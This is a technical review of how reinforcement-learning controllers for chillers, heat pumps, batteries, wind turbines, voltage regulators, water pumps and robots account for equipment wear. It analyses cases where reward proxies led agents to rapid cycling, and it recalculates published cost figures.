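Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a plant with two chillers, of which the building needed one at a time. Every five minutes the controller could switch either chiller on or off and change the temperature to which it cooled the water. Each episode lasted 12 hours. Wong and colleagues wanted one chiller to run for a few hours and then hand over to the other, so that neither would wear out early. After searching over many weights and exponents, they settled on this reward for each step:

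$$R = 30\,h^5 - 25\,[n_e \neq n_d] + 4\,p^2 - 2\,c^2$$

The second term takes away 25 points whenever the number of chillers running, n_e, differs from the number the operators want, n_d, which here is one. In the third, p = 1/(1 + w/1000), where w is the power drawn, so less power means more reward. In the last, c is how far the temperature lies outside its limits. The first term rewards equal use through

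$$h = -\frac{1}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} q_i \log q_i$$

where q_i is chiller i's share of all the running time so far. This quantity, a normalised entropy, is 0 if only one chiller has ever run and 1 if both have run equally long. It is a proxy for wear, and it takes no account of starts.

DMPO, a general-purpose learning algorithm, scored highest. It switched the chillers on and off every five minutes, so each chiller could start 72 times in 12 hours. Wong and colleagues note that such rapid cycling damages real chillers, so a term they had added to limit wear had encouraged a schedule that would cause wear.

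The reward formula explains why. A controller that swaps chillers at every step reaches an almost perfect balance within minutes and scores close to 30 points a step from then on. One that runs the first chiller for four hours gets nothing from the balance term for 48 steps, and so misses out on about 1,400 points. The power term is worth at most 4 points a step, or 576 over the whole episode, so no electricity saving could make up the difference. But DMPO's lead was slight, and the rival agent described below scored more than DMPO after the rival's first swap, so DMPO's alternation must have been far from perfect.

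The term is flawed because it gives a reward at every step for the balance achieved so far, which makes early balance worth more than balance by the end of the day. A single reward after 12 hours would have given rapid swapping no advantage over one swap at the halfway point, although it is harder for a learning agent to connect such a late reward with its earlier actions.

The rival agent had two levels. The upper level switched the chillers on and off, or handed control to the lower level for between five minutes and four hours. The lower level adjusted only the temperature setpoints. Wong and colleagues split the same reward so that the upper level received the balance and power terms and the lower level received the power and temperature terms. This agent ran each chiller for a few hours at a time. It scored lower than DMPO but used 10% less energy, because every start in the simulator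 uses extra power. It also used 17% less energy than a conventional rule that switched chillers according to the temperature.

The two-level design did not prevent fast switching. Its upper level could have earned a higher balance reward by changing chillers every few minutes, but it apparently never found that schedule. Its good behaviour therefore depended on how it searched, and a longer or better search with the same reward might have led to fast switching, as it did with DMPO. A third design let the chillers change state only once an hour, which ruled out the fastest cycling, but it sometimes ran no chiller at all and let the building overheat.

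### Why a direct penalty on switching failed

Wong and colleagues had also tried penalising frequent switching. They report that agents trained with these rewards struggled to learn "any meaningful behavior". They don't analyse the failure, but a likely cause is that the agents chose an action every five minutes. An agent begins by trying actions more or less at random. If it chose between two chillers with equal probability at each step, the chance of keeping the same one on for four hours (48 steps) would be about one in 280 trillion, so it would practically never come across the schedule the designers wanted. The two-level agent could reach that schedule by deciding once to hand over control for four hours.

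The penalty also comes long before the benefit. With the final weights, after four hours on the first chiller, the balance term gives about 0.002 points for the first five minutes on the second and about 6 points a step after an hour. Even a one-point penalty for switching would therefore outweigh the initial reward, and the easiest improvement would be never to switch. Two other algorithms, DDPG and D4PG, settled on such fixed schedules even without a penalty, running one chiller or both for the whole episode.

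Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, note that an agent that is still exploring changes its commands constantly, so a penalty on changes can outweigh the rest of the reward. They therefore use a logarithmic penalty, which grows more slowly than the size of the change. With the weights they chose, however, this makes little difference when the agent acts purely at random. An agent randomly switching seven fans with four speeds each would lose about 26 points a step under their linear penalty and 25 under the logarithmic one.

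### A price on every compressor start

Ahmed and colleagues approached wear more directly, charging the controller €0.0133 for each start (€2,000 spread over 150,000 starts). The reward at each step is

$$r = -\left(J^{\text{disc}} + J^{\text{cost}} + J^{\text{wear}}\right)$$

where J^disc is discomfort in kelvin-hours (one degree outside the comfort range for one hour counts as one), J^cost is the electricity bill in euros and J^wear is the charge for starts. A surcharge applies to starts less than an hour apart.

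They trained two algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on this reward for five million steps each, using a fast approximate model. They then tested the controllers against the built-in PI controller in BOPTEST, a public collection of detailed building simulations. The test covers two fortnights. According to *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), one is in late January, around the year's peak heating day, and the other is in late April, around a typical heating day.

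| Period | Controller | Starts a day | Wear (€ a day) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Electricity cost (€/m²) | Energy (kWh/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Built-in | 1.07 | 0.014 | 8.38 | 0.909 | 3.478 |
| Peak | SAC | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.013 | 3.860 |
| Peak | PPO | 4.29 | 0.057 | 6.9 | 0.631 | 2.436 |
| Typical | Built-in | 1.50 | 0.020 | 9.45 | 0.413 | 1.773 |
| Typical | SAC | 0 | 0 | 6.32 | 0.631 | 2.721 |
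| Typical | PPO | 2.64 | 0.035 | 9.09 | 0.255 | 1.107 |

SAC varied the compressor's speed and never switched it off. PPO's control was close to bang-bang. It kept the compressor fully off for 61% of the peak period and 82% of the typical one, and otherwise tended to run it at full power. SAC's electricity cost 11.5% more than the built-in controller's in the peak period and 53% more in the typical period. Ahmed and colleagues use the peak-period figure when they describe the extra cost as modest.

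### Whether the avoided wear pays for the electricity

Ahmed and colleagues argue that SAC's smooth running saves more money than it costs. Over the peak fortnight it avoided the built-in controller's 15 starts, which they value at €0.20, and they compare this with an extra electricity cost of €0.10.

That €0.10 is the difference between the two cost figures in the table, which are labelled in euros. BOPTEST, however, reports cost per square metre. *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, from its publisher, the building simulation association IBPSA, defines cost as the bill divided by the floor area, and energy in the same way. The house measures 12 by 16 metres, according to IBPSA's *Test Cases*, or 192 square metres. SAC's extra electricity therefore cost about €20, a hundred times the value of the avoided starts.

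The energy figures confirm this reading. If the built-in controller had used 3.478 kWh in total, it would have heated a family house for two weeks in January on an average of 10 watts. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026), which used the same simulated house, reports that the fan and water pump alone draw 531 watts whenever the compressor runs. Multiplying the 10-watt average by 192 gives a plausible 2 kilowatts.

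The corrected figures are enough to calculate how much a start would have to cost to change the conclusion about each controller.

| Change from the built-in controller | Electricity over 14 days | Starts over 14 days | Break-even price per start | Compressor life at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, peak | €20 more | 15 fewer | €1.33 | 1,500 starts |
| SAC, typical | €42 more | 21 fewer | €1.99 | 1,000 starts |
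| PPO, peak | €53 less | 45 more | €1.18 | 1,700 starts |
| PPO, typical | €30 less | 16 more | €1.90 | 1,050 starts |

PPO's frequent cycling becomes unprofitable once each start costs about €1.20 to €1.90 in wear, roughly 90 to 140 times what Ahmed and colleagues assumed. For wear to cost that much, a €2,000 compressor would have to fail after one or two thousand starts. These calculations leave out comfort, which SAC greatly improved in the peak period, and an owner might pay €20 for that improvement. The case for SAC then rests much more on comfort than on wear.

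The break-even prices for PPO are also upper limits. Most of its saving probably came from heating less, which doesn't in itself require more starts, so a controller that heated as little with fewer starts would beat PPO at a much lower price. By the benchmark's measure, PPO caused slightly less discomfort than the built-in controller in both periods, although Ahmed and colleagues dismiss its low bills as the result of leaving the house cold. PPO may have had plenty of heating to save because the built-in controller aims for 5.5 degrees above the lower comfort limit while the house is empty, according to the plant's documentation from OpenModelica, an open-source simulation project.

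At the assumed rating of 150,000 starts, PPO's peak-period cycling of 4.29 starts a day would take about 96 years to wear out the compressor. It would do so in 15 years only if the compressor failed after about 23,500 starts. DMPO cycles far more often. A chiller that started every ten minutes, day and night, would reach 150,000 starts in less than three years. That rating is for a household compressor, not a large chiller.

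### Which agent did better on the reward

The unit of the electricity cost also matters for what the agents learned. The reward, as Ahmed and colleagues write it, multiplies the heat pump's full power by the electricity price, which gives the bill for the whole house. Under the built-in controller, electricity then costs about €12.50 a day in the peak period and wear costs 1.4 cents, so the wear charge could hardly have influenced either agent.

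Adding the three terms for the peak fortnight, without the surcharge, gives totals of about 129 for PPO, 183 for the built-in controller and 195 for SAC, where lower is better. By this measure, PPO would have learned its objective well, and SAC would have scored worst despite sparing the compressor. In the chiller study, too, the gentler agent earned less reward.

If the training model instead expressed power per square metre, as the benchmark's results do, each start would have counted 192 times as much relative to electricity, equivalent to about €2.55. SAC would then have much the lowest total, at about 1.8 compared with 8.3 for PPO and 9.5 for the built-in controller, and PPO's cycling would be a failure to learn. The formula as written favours the first reading.

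Either way, the penalty per start can't by itself explain why the agents differed, since both faced the same one. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms. SAC receives a bonus during training for keeping its actions varied. They think this steers it towards intermediate power, and that PPO can more easily mix full power with none. This is plausible, but they don't report the spread over repeated training runs. They also report no run with the penalty set to zero, which would be needed to tell whether it changed SAC's behaviour at all.

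### Running at a thousandth of full power

SAC's record of no starts also depends on the threshold for counting the compressor as running. For learned controllers, Ahmed and colleagues counted it as on whenever the command exceeded 0.001, a thousandth of full capacity. They acknowledge that this is permissive and that a real machine's minimum of 10 to 20% would be a stricter test. SAC's commands went as low as 0.007 in the peak period and 0.001 in the typical one.

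SAC's average command in the typical period was 0.098. If heat output is roughly proportional to the command, a real machine with a 20% minimum would have to be off about half the time to deliver the same heat. One with a 10% minimum could only just match that average by running constantly at its lowest setting, so it couldn't vary its output as SAC did. Some cycling would be unavoidable in mild weather, though perhaps only once or twice a day, because a heated floor stores warmth for hours.

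Ahmed and colleagues used a different test for the built-in controller, counting it as running when the heat pump drew more than 50 watts. A heat pump that delivers 15 kilowatts of heat draws perhaps 5 kilowatts of electricity at full power, so 50 watts corresponds to a command of about 0.01. SAC's lowest commands in both periods fall below that, so by the same test SAC might have made some starts after all.

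Constant running also uses extra electricity. In the simulated house, the fan and water pump switch on at any command above zero, and at 531 watts they would use about 178 kWh in a fortnight of uninterrupted operation. SAC used 182 kWh more than the built-in controller in the typical period. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the extra heat SAC delivered, but part of it must have come from running the fan and pump when the built-in controller would have turned them off. That part depends on how long the built-in controller ran. If it was off half the time, the fan and pump account for about half of the difference.

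Other researchers have built the lower limit into the controller. *What price to pay?* (2025), for instance, tests two predictive controllers on the same house, one constrained by the heat pump's minimum operating power and one without that constraint.

### Cycling in other simulated buildings

Yang and colleagues measured how steadily different controllers ran the seven fan units of a simulated office in Hebei, China. Their own learning controller, which was penalized for changing fan speed, scored 6.9 on their index of fluctuation, compared with 8.4 for the steadiest rival learning controller and 10.4 for a predictive controller. Their controller also used the least energy and caused the least discomfort, so steadier operation did not require more energy or less comfort in this simulation. The controllers differ in how they forecast and learn as well, so the penalty can account for only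 part of these results.

Their index shows how hard it is to choose a proxy for wear. It adds up the squares of the changes in speed setting, so a jump of three settings, from off to high, counts as 9, while three single steps count as 3. The logarithmic penalty ranks these the other way round, at 1.4 for the jump and 2.1 for the three steps. Training an agent on that penalty would therefore favour the jump, which the index scores as worse. Neither measure distinguishes starting a fan from speeding up one that is already turning, although the two may wear a motor very differently.

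Some studies penalize switching but don't report how many times the equipment started. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) simulated four university chillers and included a mild penalty for frequent switching in the controller's reward. The controller used 28% less electricity over two months than the existing rules did. The results cover energy, efficiency, temperatures and load, but they don't show whether the chillers started more often or less.

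The energy saving can also be small. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) reports that in a simulated plant where an agent chose how many chillers to run, the entire energy saving over a well-tuned rule was 1.3%. The agent had learned essentially the rule that operators already use. A few extra chiller starts a day could cancel a gain of that size. Where the existing rules are poor, as they may have been on Musgrave and colleagues' campus, a controller can save more energy and so can cause more wear before the gain is lost.

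Energy use alone is a poor guide to how often a controller starts the compressor. When Liebeskind and colleagues gave comfort its largest weight in their main comparison, SAC, another learning algorithm and a predictive controller differed by at most 2% in energy use on the heat pump benchmark. On the same simulated house, Ahmed and colleagues found that with the same reward, one algorithm could start the compressor four times a day and another not at all. Liebeskind and colleagues did not compare starts, so their three controllers may have started the compressor at quite different rates despite their similar energy use.

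### Machines that never age

Simulators are good for finding out what behaviour a reward leads to. When Liebeskind and colleagues gave comfort too little weight, their controllers stopped heating the house. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator that Wong and colleagues used. The simulator's easiest task rewards only low power use, so the best policy is to run no chillers, and three algorithms learned this within about 100 training steps. A researcher can also change a single term in the reward and run the same fortnight again to show that the term caused a change in behaviour. This is hard to establish in a real building because the weather never repeats.

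Nothing in these simulated plants wears out. Chervonyi and colleagues' equations describe heat, water flow and electrical power. The outputs OpenModelica lists for the heat pump include temperatures, heat flows and powers, but not the compressor's condition. The simulated compressor performs as well on its millionth start as on its first. Ahmed and colleagues' study includes wear only as a price, which they calculated beforehand from an assumed rating of 150,000 starts. Had they assumed 15,000, the simulated machine would have behaved the same.

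Even the simulated behaviour is only as reliable as the model. SAC could avoid stopping because the simulated compressor accepts commands that a real one could not follow. *From Data to Valves* ranks evidence about learning controllers on five levels and describes the first, a comparison inside a simulator, as "a statement about the surrogate", meaning the model that stands in for the building. The paper's own valve controller completed its simulated tests and then ran on 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel in shadow mode, where the system records the controller's commands without carrying them out. Its engineers concluded that only a trial in which the controller moves the valves could show whether it outperforms the existing one. In a trial of a few months, engineers could also count valve movements and compressor starts, but that would be too short for many machines to fail.

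## Simulated power grids, batteries, wind turbines and water pumps

The simulated heat pumps and chillers never aged, so researchers could only count starts and multiply them by an assumed price. Simulated batteries can wear out, because laboratory tests have produced formulas for how cells lose capacity. Wind-farm simulators calculate the forces on blades, shafts and towers, and engineers use those forces to estimate fatigue. Controllers for water pumps and for the switches that regulate voltage in power grids usually still count operations, if they account for wear at all.

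### Battery trades that lose money once ageing counts

A battery owner can practise arbitrage by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. The owner pays for a new battery only when the old one wears out, but *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that the cost of each trade should still include ageing, because ageing can change which trades are worth making.

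Much of the ageing depends on depth of discharge, the share of the battery's capacity that one cycle uses. Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation*, use a formula for a common lithium-ion chemistry. The cost of one cycle of depth δ is

$$\frac{R}{\eta}\times 5.24\times 10^{-4}\times \delta^{2.03}$$

where R is the price of a replacement battery and η is the share of stored energy that survives discharging. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the cost. One cycle at half depth therefore does about twice as much damage as two cycles at quarter depth, although both deliver the same energy.

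For example, a 10 kilowatt-hour (kWh) home battery might cost $5,000 to replace and lose 8% of the energy when charging and another 8% when discharging. Electricity costs 12 cents per kWh at night and 33 cents in the evening. Charging the battery from 10% to 90% at night takes 8.7 kWh from the grid and costs $1.04. Discharging it in the evening supplies 7.36 kWh, worth $2.43, so the trade appears to earn $1.39. But the cycle also causes $1.81 worth of battery ageing, so the owner loses about 42 cents.

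A trade half as deep earns 69 cents and causes 44 cents of ageing, for a net profit of 25 cents. At these prices, the most profitable depth is about 31%. The deep trade would make money only if a replacement battery cost less than about $3,800.

Real batteries charge and discharge irregularly, so engineers use rainflow counting, a method from the study of metal fatigue, to divide their charging history into cycles. If a battery recharges briefly during a long discharge, the interruption counts as a small cycle and the long discharge still counts as a deep one. The wear attributed to a command therefore depends on what the battery did hours earlier and what it does next. *Intraday Battery Dispatch for Hybrid Renewable Energy Assets* (2025) points out that this makes rainflow counting incompatible with dynamic programming, a standard method that optimises one step at a time.

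A simple alternative is to assign the same wear cost to every kWh discharged, however deep the cycle. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues compared this flat cost with one that rises with depth, using a conventional optimiser for both. On ten test days, the flat cost led to $1.29 of battery ageing instead of $0.58 and saved only 3 cents of electricity. The household's total cost rose by 2.3%, but most of that total is an electricity bill that no battery could remove.

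Some learning controllers protected the battery too much. A neural network trained on the approximate, depth-dependent ageing cost cut ageing to $0.15, but gave up so much cheap electricity that its total cost was 8.1% above the optimiser's. The same network trained on the exact rainflow cost came within 1.7% of the optimiser's total. A reinforcement learning controller given the exact cost caused only $0.16 of ageing, but its total was 17.9% above the optimiser's.

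A controller can reduce battery ageing without sacrificing much profit. In a 180-day simulation of a station that swaps vehicle batteries, *Degradation-Aware Model Predictive Control for Battery Swapping Stations under Energy Arbitrage* (2025) found that a simple predictive controller that included the cost of ageing earned about as much as a rule-based one, and its ageing cost was 17% lower. But the batteries aged unevenly, so some could wear out well before others.

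Leaving ageing out also understates operating costs. *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) reports that the operating cost of a building's batteries and electric cars looked 34% lower in summer and 32% lower in winter when the calculation ignored ageing.

### A grid battery over its whole life

Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*, simulated up to 20 years of operation for a battery that could deliver 5 megawatts for an hour in the British market at 2024 prices. Besides arbitrage, the battery sold frequency response, meaning the grid operator paid it to stand ready to charge or discharge when the grid's frequency drifted from 50 hertz.

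Xia and colleagues tested six versions of a predictive controller that used no learning and made a new two-day plan each day. A more detailed model then calculated how much capacity the battery had lost. The battery reached the end of its life when it fell to 80% of its original capacity. Some versions counted only ageing from charging and discharging, and others added calendar ageing, which happens even when a battery sits idle and is faster at high charge. The ageing cost followed either a straight line or a series of short lines that approximated a curve.

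| Treatment of ageing | Lifetime revenue (£ million) | Life (years) | Revenue per year (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 4.02 | 13.8 | 291 |
| Daily limit on cycles | 4.38 | 15.2 | 288 |
| Cycling, straight line | 4.92 | over 20 | 246 |
| Cycling and calendar, straight line | 4.60 | over 20 | 230 |
| Cycling, curve | 4.76 | 16.6 | 287 |
| Cycling and calendar, curve | 5.32 | 18.7 | 285 |

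The controller that ignored ageing earned the most per year but the least over the battery's life. The best controller earned 2% less per year but kept the battery working for almost five years longer. It planned only two days ahead, but its plans included a penalty for lost capacity to account for the long-term effects of ageing.

These totals assume that the owner does not replace the battery. If the owner instead replaces each worn-out battery, at constant prices and with no discounting, the best controller needs fewer replacements than the one that ignores ageing. But it also earns about £6,400 a year less before replacement costs, so it is more profitable overall only if a battery costs more than about £336,000, or £67 per kWh of capacity.

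The ranking also depends on how much the owner values future income. The best controller kept its lead at discount rates up to 15%, but at 19.9% the one that ignored ageing overtook all the others. An owner who discounts the future that heavily may prefer to use the battery intensively, even if it wears out sooner.

The straight-line versions were too cautious. In the first year, the one that counted both kinds of ageing committed about 86% of its capacity to a fast frequency service that moves little energy, while the best controller committed 27%. Xia and colleagues say that the more detailed cost curve raised revenue by up to 16%, but that is relative to the controller that earned £4.60 million. The gain over the better straight-line version, which earned £4.92 million, is 8%.

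Two features of the test favour the controllers that plan around ageing. All six versions had exact data on future prices and grid frequency, so none had to rely on forecasts to calculate whether sparing the battery now would be worthwhile later. The detailed battery model used the ageing formulas that the best controller approximated, but a real battery might age differently.

### Wind turbines that shelter one another

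A wind turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air. Wake steering turns an upstream turbine slightly away from the wind so that its wake passes beside the next turbine instead of through it. The upstream turbine loses less power than the next one gains. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026), a wind-tunnel study, trains its controller for power alone, though it acknowledges that structural loads and component lifetime are part of the wider problem.

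Engineers usually summarise those loads as a damage-equivalent load (DEL). The forces on a blade vary constantly, and the DEL is the size of a steady, repeated swing that would do the same fatigue damage. Thedin, Barter and colleagues (2025), in *Load assessment of a wind farm considering negative and positive yaw misalignment*, calculate it as

$$\text{DEL} = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_k n_k L_k^{\,m}\right)^{1/m}$$

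where n_k is the number of load swings of size L_k, T is the length of the record in seconds, and m is the slope of the material's fatigue curve. The equivalent swing repeats once a second.

Damage grows as the DEL raised to the power m, which Thedin and colleagues set to 4 for steel parts and 10 for composite blades. A 10% higher DEL therefore causes 1.46 times as much damage in a steel shaft and 2.6 times as much in a blade, so small changes in load can mean large changes in lifetime.

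A simulation of five 15-megawatt turbines in a row tested fixed steering angles in both directions at one wind speed. No controller chose the angles, so the results show what a controller could gain or lose. In some winds, turning the turbines anticlockwise, seen from above, lost up to 2% of the power but reduced loads by more than 25%. In a steel part, a 25% lower damage-equivalent load cuts fatigue damage by about two-thirds. A controller rewarded only for power would choose the more damaging direction to gain up to 2% more power.

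The asymmetry comes partly from the weight of the blades. As a blade descends, gravity and the wind bend it the same way, and as it rises they oppose each other. A wake over the descending side weakens the wind where the two forces add up, which makes the swings in bending smaller, while a wake over the rising side makes them larger.

Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested learning controllers with and without a penalty for high blade loads on three simulated turbines in a row. Each turbine had its own agent, and all three agents shared a reward for producing more power than turbines that simply face the wind. The penalty applied when the highest load at any blade root exceeded the highest load under ordinary control by more than 10%, 20% or 30%.

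All versions produced more power than ordinary control in a 50-minute test with turbulence they had not encountered before. Without a penalty, the blade loads rose on the second turbine and fell on the first. The 20% and 30% limits reduced the increase but usually also reduced power. The agents with the 10% limit exceeded it in the test and produced more power than those with the 20% limit. A penalty discourages agents from exceeding a limit but does not prevent it, a problem that constrained reinforcement learning is meant to solve.

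A controller that stays within its load limit may still cause a lot of wear. If m is 10 for these blades too, a 30% higher DEL uses up fatigue life almost 14 times as fast. The blades would not necessarily fail early, since steering is useful only in some winds and they may have fatigue life to spare. But a designer who considers 30% a moderate allowance should check how many years of blade life it would use up.

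Wake steering can also reduce wear overall. *Lifetime fatigue response due to wake steering* examined a pair of utility-scale turbines and found more lifetime fatigue in some parts of the steered turbine, but less in the downwind turbine and the pair combined. An owner still has to check each part separately, because a part with more fatigue can fail early even when the combined fatigue is lower.

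### Moving the blades to mix the wake

Another method leaves the turbine facing the wind and tilts each blade back and forth as the rotor turns. This twists the wake into a helix, which mixes with the surrounding air and recovers its speed sooner. Engineers fix the tilting pattern in advance, so the turbine's controller does not learn.

van der Hoek, Dammann and van Wingerden (2026), in *Gaussian process surrogate modeling for efficient controller tuning and fatigue load prediction*, found that the helix raised the combined power of two simulated 22-megawatt turbines by 7.5% when the blades tilted by about 4 degrees each way. In a second case, which included loads, the gain was about 4%. Part of the difference came from the wind speed and part from the simulator. One program put the upstream turbine's own power loss at 2% and another put it at 5%, for the same blade movement.

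On the upstream turbine, the extra load at the blade roots and on the main shaft was about as large as the load from standing in another turbine's wake. The extra load on the pitch bearings, on which the blades swivel, was much larger. The measure of that load includes how far the bearings travel. *On wind farm wake mixing strategies using dynamic individual pitch control* (2020) gives this travel as 1.69 degrees per second under the helix method, which adds up to about 17 full turns an hour, and zero under a static setting.

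The benefit is smaller across a whole farm, because turbines stand directly behind one another only in some wind directions. For 69 offshore turbines, *Steady-state evaluation of fatigue loads for the helix wake-mixing control method* (2026) estimates that the method would produce up to 1.1% more energy a year but increase fatigue in every part examined, most of all in the pitch bearings. Whether the extra energy justifies the added wear depends largely on the cost of replacing a bearing at sea.

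### Tap changers and capacitor switches

Voltage in a local power network changes with demand and with the output of solar panels. A tap changer corrects the voltage in steps by connecting to a different point on a transformer's winding, without interrupting the current. Capacitor banks raise the voltage when they switch on. Both have mechanical contacts that wear out after a limited number of operations. The simulated network in *Decision-focused Conservation Voltage Reduction to Consider the Cascading Impact of Forecast Errors* (2026) has a tap changer with 21 positions, 1% apart, and three capacitor banks with three steps each. These devices have to keep the voltage within 5% of its nominal value.

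Older controllers often protect the contacts without an explicit wear term. In *The GIST Korea Test System* (2026), a model of the Korean grid, a conventional rule moves the tap one step at a time and ignores small errors, which stops it from stepping back and forth. Engineers who replace such a rule with an optimiser remove this protection unless they add something in its place.

Some optimisers do not yet account for the cost of operating the equipment they control. *Volt/VAR Optimization in Transmission Networks with Discrete-Control Devices* (2026) finds worthwhile savings from adjusting taps and capacitors in high-voltage grids but leaves that cost to future work. By contrast, the learning controller in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) is penalised for unnecessary capacitor switching as well as energy losses.

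A made-up example shows how much such a term could matter. A network supplies 5 megawatts and loses 3% of it, or 150 kilowatts, in its wires. Raising the voltage by one tap reduces the current and saves about 3 kilowatts. From 9 am to 5 pm, sun and cloud alternate every 15 minutes, and in the sunny periods the higher tap would push the voltage over its limit. Each cloudy quarter-hour on the higher tap saves 0.75 kWh, worth 7.5 cents. If the contacts need a $20,000 overhaul after 100,000 operations, each operation costs 20 cents.

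| Objective | Operations a day | Extra losses | Contact wear | Time to overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 32 | none | $6.40 | 9 years |
| Losses plus 20 cents per operation | 2 | $1.13 | $0.40 | 137 years |

The first controller lowers the tap whenever the sun comes out and raises it again behind each cloud. The second lowers it in the morning and leaves it there until late afternoon, which costs slightly more in losses but saves the owner almost $5 a day overall. The two plans would cost the same if each tap operation cost 3.75 cents. On a day of steady sunshine, both controllers would move the tap twice, and the missing term would do no harm.

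### Water pumps and the price of a start

Water companies can save money by filling their tanks when electricity is cheap. The predictive controller in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) minimises electricity cost within limits on pump flow and tank level. In *The Battle of the Water Futures* (2025), a benchmark for planning water systems, energy is the only operating cost of a pumping station. Each pump's purchase price includes its maintenance, so extra starts add no cost.

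Starting a pump sends a surge of current through the motor, which heats its windings, and puts a sudden load on the shaft and seals. The repair may come years later, and nobody can tell which start caused it. But the schedule determines the number of starts, so an optimiser can count them while it compares plans. The cost per start is then the cost of an overhaul divided by the number of starts between overhauls, which is how Ahmed and colleagues calculated it for their heat-pump compressor.

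Under an ordinary tariff, including the wear cost of each start may not change the pump's schedule. Suppose a 100-kilowatt pump must run for 12 hours a day. Electricity costs 10 cents per kWh from midnight to 6 am, 12 cents from 10 am to 2 pm, 14 cents from 8 pm to 10 pm, and 20 cents at all other times. The cheapest plan with one start costs $164 a day. A second start cuts this to $148 and a third to $136, and further starts save nothing. If the pump needs a $10,000 overhaul every 20,000 starts, each start adds 50 cents of wear. The third start saves $12, so three starts a day is the best plan with or without the wear term, and the pump goes about 18 years between overhauls.

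Prices that change every half-hour could lead to many more starts. Moving half an hour of pumping to a period that is 1 cent cheaper saves 50 cents, enough to pay for a start. A company might then want a fixed limit on the number of starts as well as a price on each one, because a motor needs time to cool between starts and the savings on electricity would not make up for burnt-out windings.

The number of starts is a poorer guide to pressure surges. When the flow in a pipe changes suddenly, the pressure changes by

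$$\Delta p = \rho\, a\, \Delta v$$

where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe and Δv is the change in flow speed. With a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, abruptly stopping water that moves at 1 metre per second changes the pressure by about 10 bar. The surge is smaller if the change takes longer than the wave needs to reach the end of the pipe and return, which is 4 seconds for a 2-kilometre main. A pump that speeds up and slows down gently may therefore start often without straining the pipes, while one abrupt stop could burst a weak joint.

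The scheduling layer may not decide when pumps start. In *Optimizing Photovoltaic Panel Quantity for Water Distribution Networks* (2024), a lower-level controller runs the number of pumps that uses the least power. A limit on pump starts in the schedule would not restrict that controller.

### When wear changes which controller is best

Ignoring wear reversed the ranking most clearly for the grid battery, where the option with the highest yearly revenue had the lowest lifetime revenue. In the wind simulations, the steering directions differed so little in power that a small weight on loads could reverse the choice between them. In the tap-changer example, the ranking reverses if each operation costs more than 3.75 cents, but a pump start would have to cost more than $12 to change the best plan under the ordinary tariff.

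A wear term can also make a controller perform worse if the underlying model is crude. When Xia and colleagues added calendar ageing, lifetime revenue rose by 12% for the controller with the curved cost but fell by 6.5% for the straight-line version, because that controller was already too cautious.

For wind turbines, small errors in predicted loads become larger errors in estimated fatigue damage, because the damage depends on the load raised to a power. The model that van der Hoek and colleagues use to predict loads is typically wrong by less than 2% at the blade root. With an exponent of 10, a 2% error changes the estimated damage by about a fifth. One of the two simulators in the benchmark *WFCRL* (2025) does not calculate structural loads, so the penalty uses a rougher measure based on estimates of turbulence and wind speed across the rotor. An agent could therefore reduce the penalty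 without reducing the actual loads by as much.

The tap-changer and pump examples assume that every operation does the same harm. Contacts that move under heavy current probably wear faster than average, and a pump that stops suddenly strains the pipes more than one that slows gradually. A controller that only counts operations places no extra penalty on the most harmful ones.

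## Experiments on robots and tools

Outside the simulator, learning controllers have broken real gears, overheated real motors and used tools until they snapped.

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for miniature humanoid robots in a simulator where gears could not break. On the real robots, fast gaits and hard kicks often broke the knee gears. The reward had not accounted for this damage, so the team added one term penalising peaks of torque (turning force) above 5 newton-metres, and breakages became rare. The robots still walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for their hand-programmed gait.

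### Why learned controllers shake motors

Other damage comes from commands that change direction many times a second. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) reproduced the problem in a simple task in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. The controller receives the gap between a value and its target and outputs how far to move the value, so the best command equals the gap. The trained controllers instead came close to bang-bang control: they took large steps whatever the size of the gap, overshot, and kept oscillating around the target.

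An ordinary reward does not penalize changes in the command. Mysore and colleagues also found that swings in the command tend to be worse when the controller acts much faster than the machine can respond, presumably because the machine averages them out and they barely affect its tracking.

Real sensors add noise. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound the rate at which the command *a* changes by

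$$\left\|\frac{da}{dt}\right\| \le \|J\|\left(\left\|\frac{ds}{dt}\right\| + \left\|\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}\right\|\right)$$

where *s* is the true state of the machine, ε is the sensor noise and *J* measures how strongly the command responds to small changes in the readings. In a simulator without noise the last term is zero, so an oversensitive controller can look smooth until it runs on a real machine.

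The heat in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the torque. A torque that alternates between 3 units and −1 unit averages 1 but produces five times as much heat as a steady torque of 1. Each reversal also knocks the gear teeth together across the small gap between them, and the extra current drains and warms the battery.

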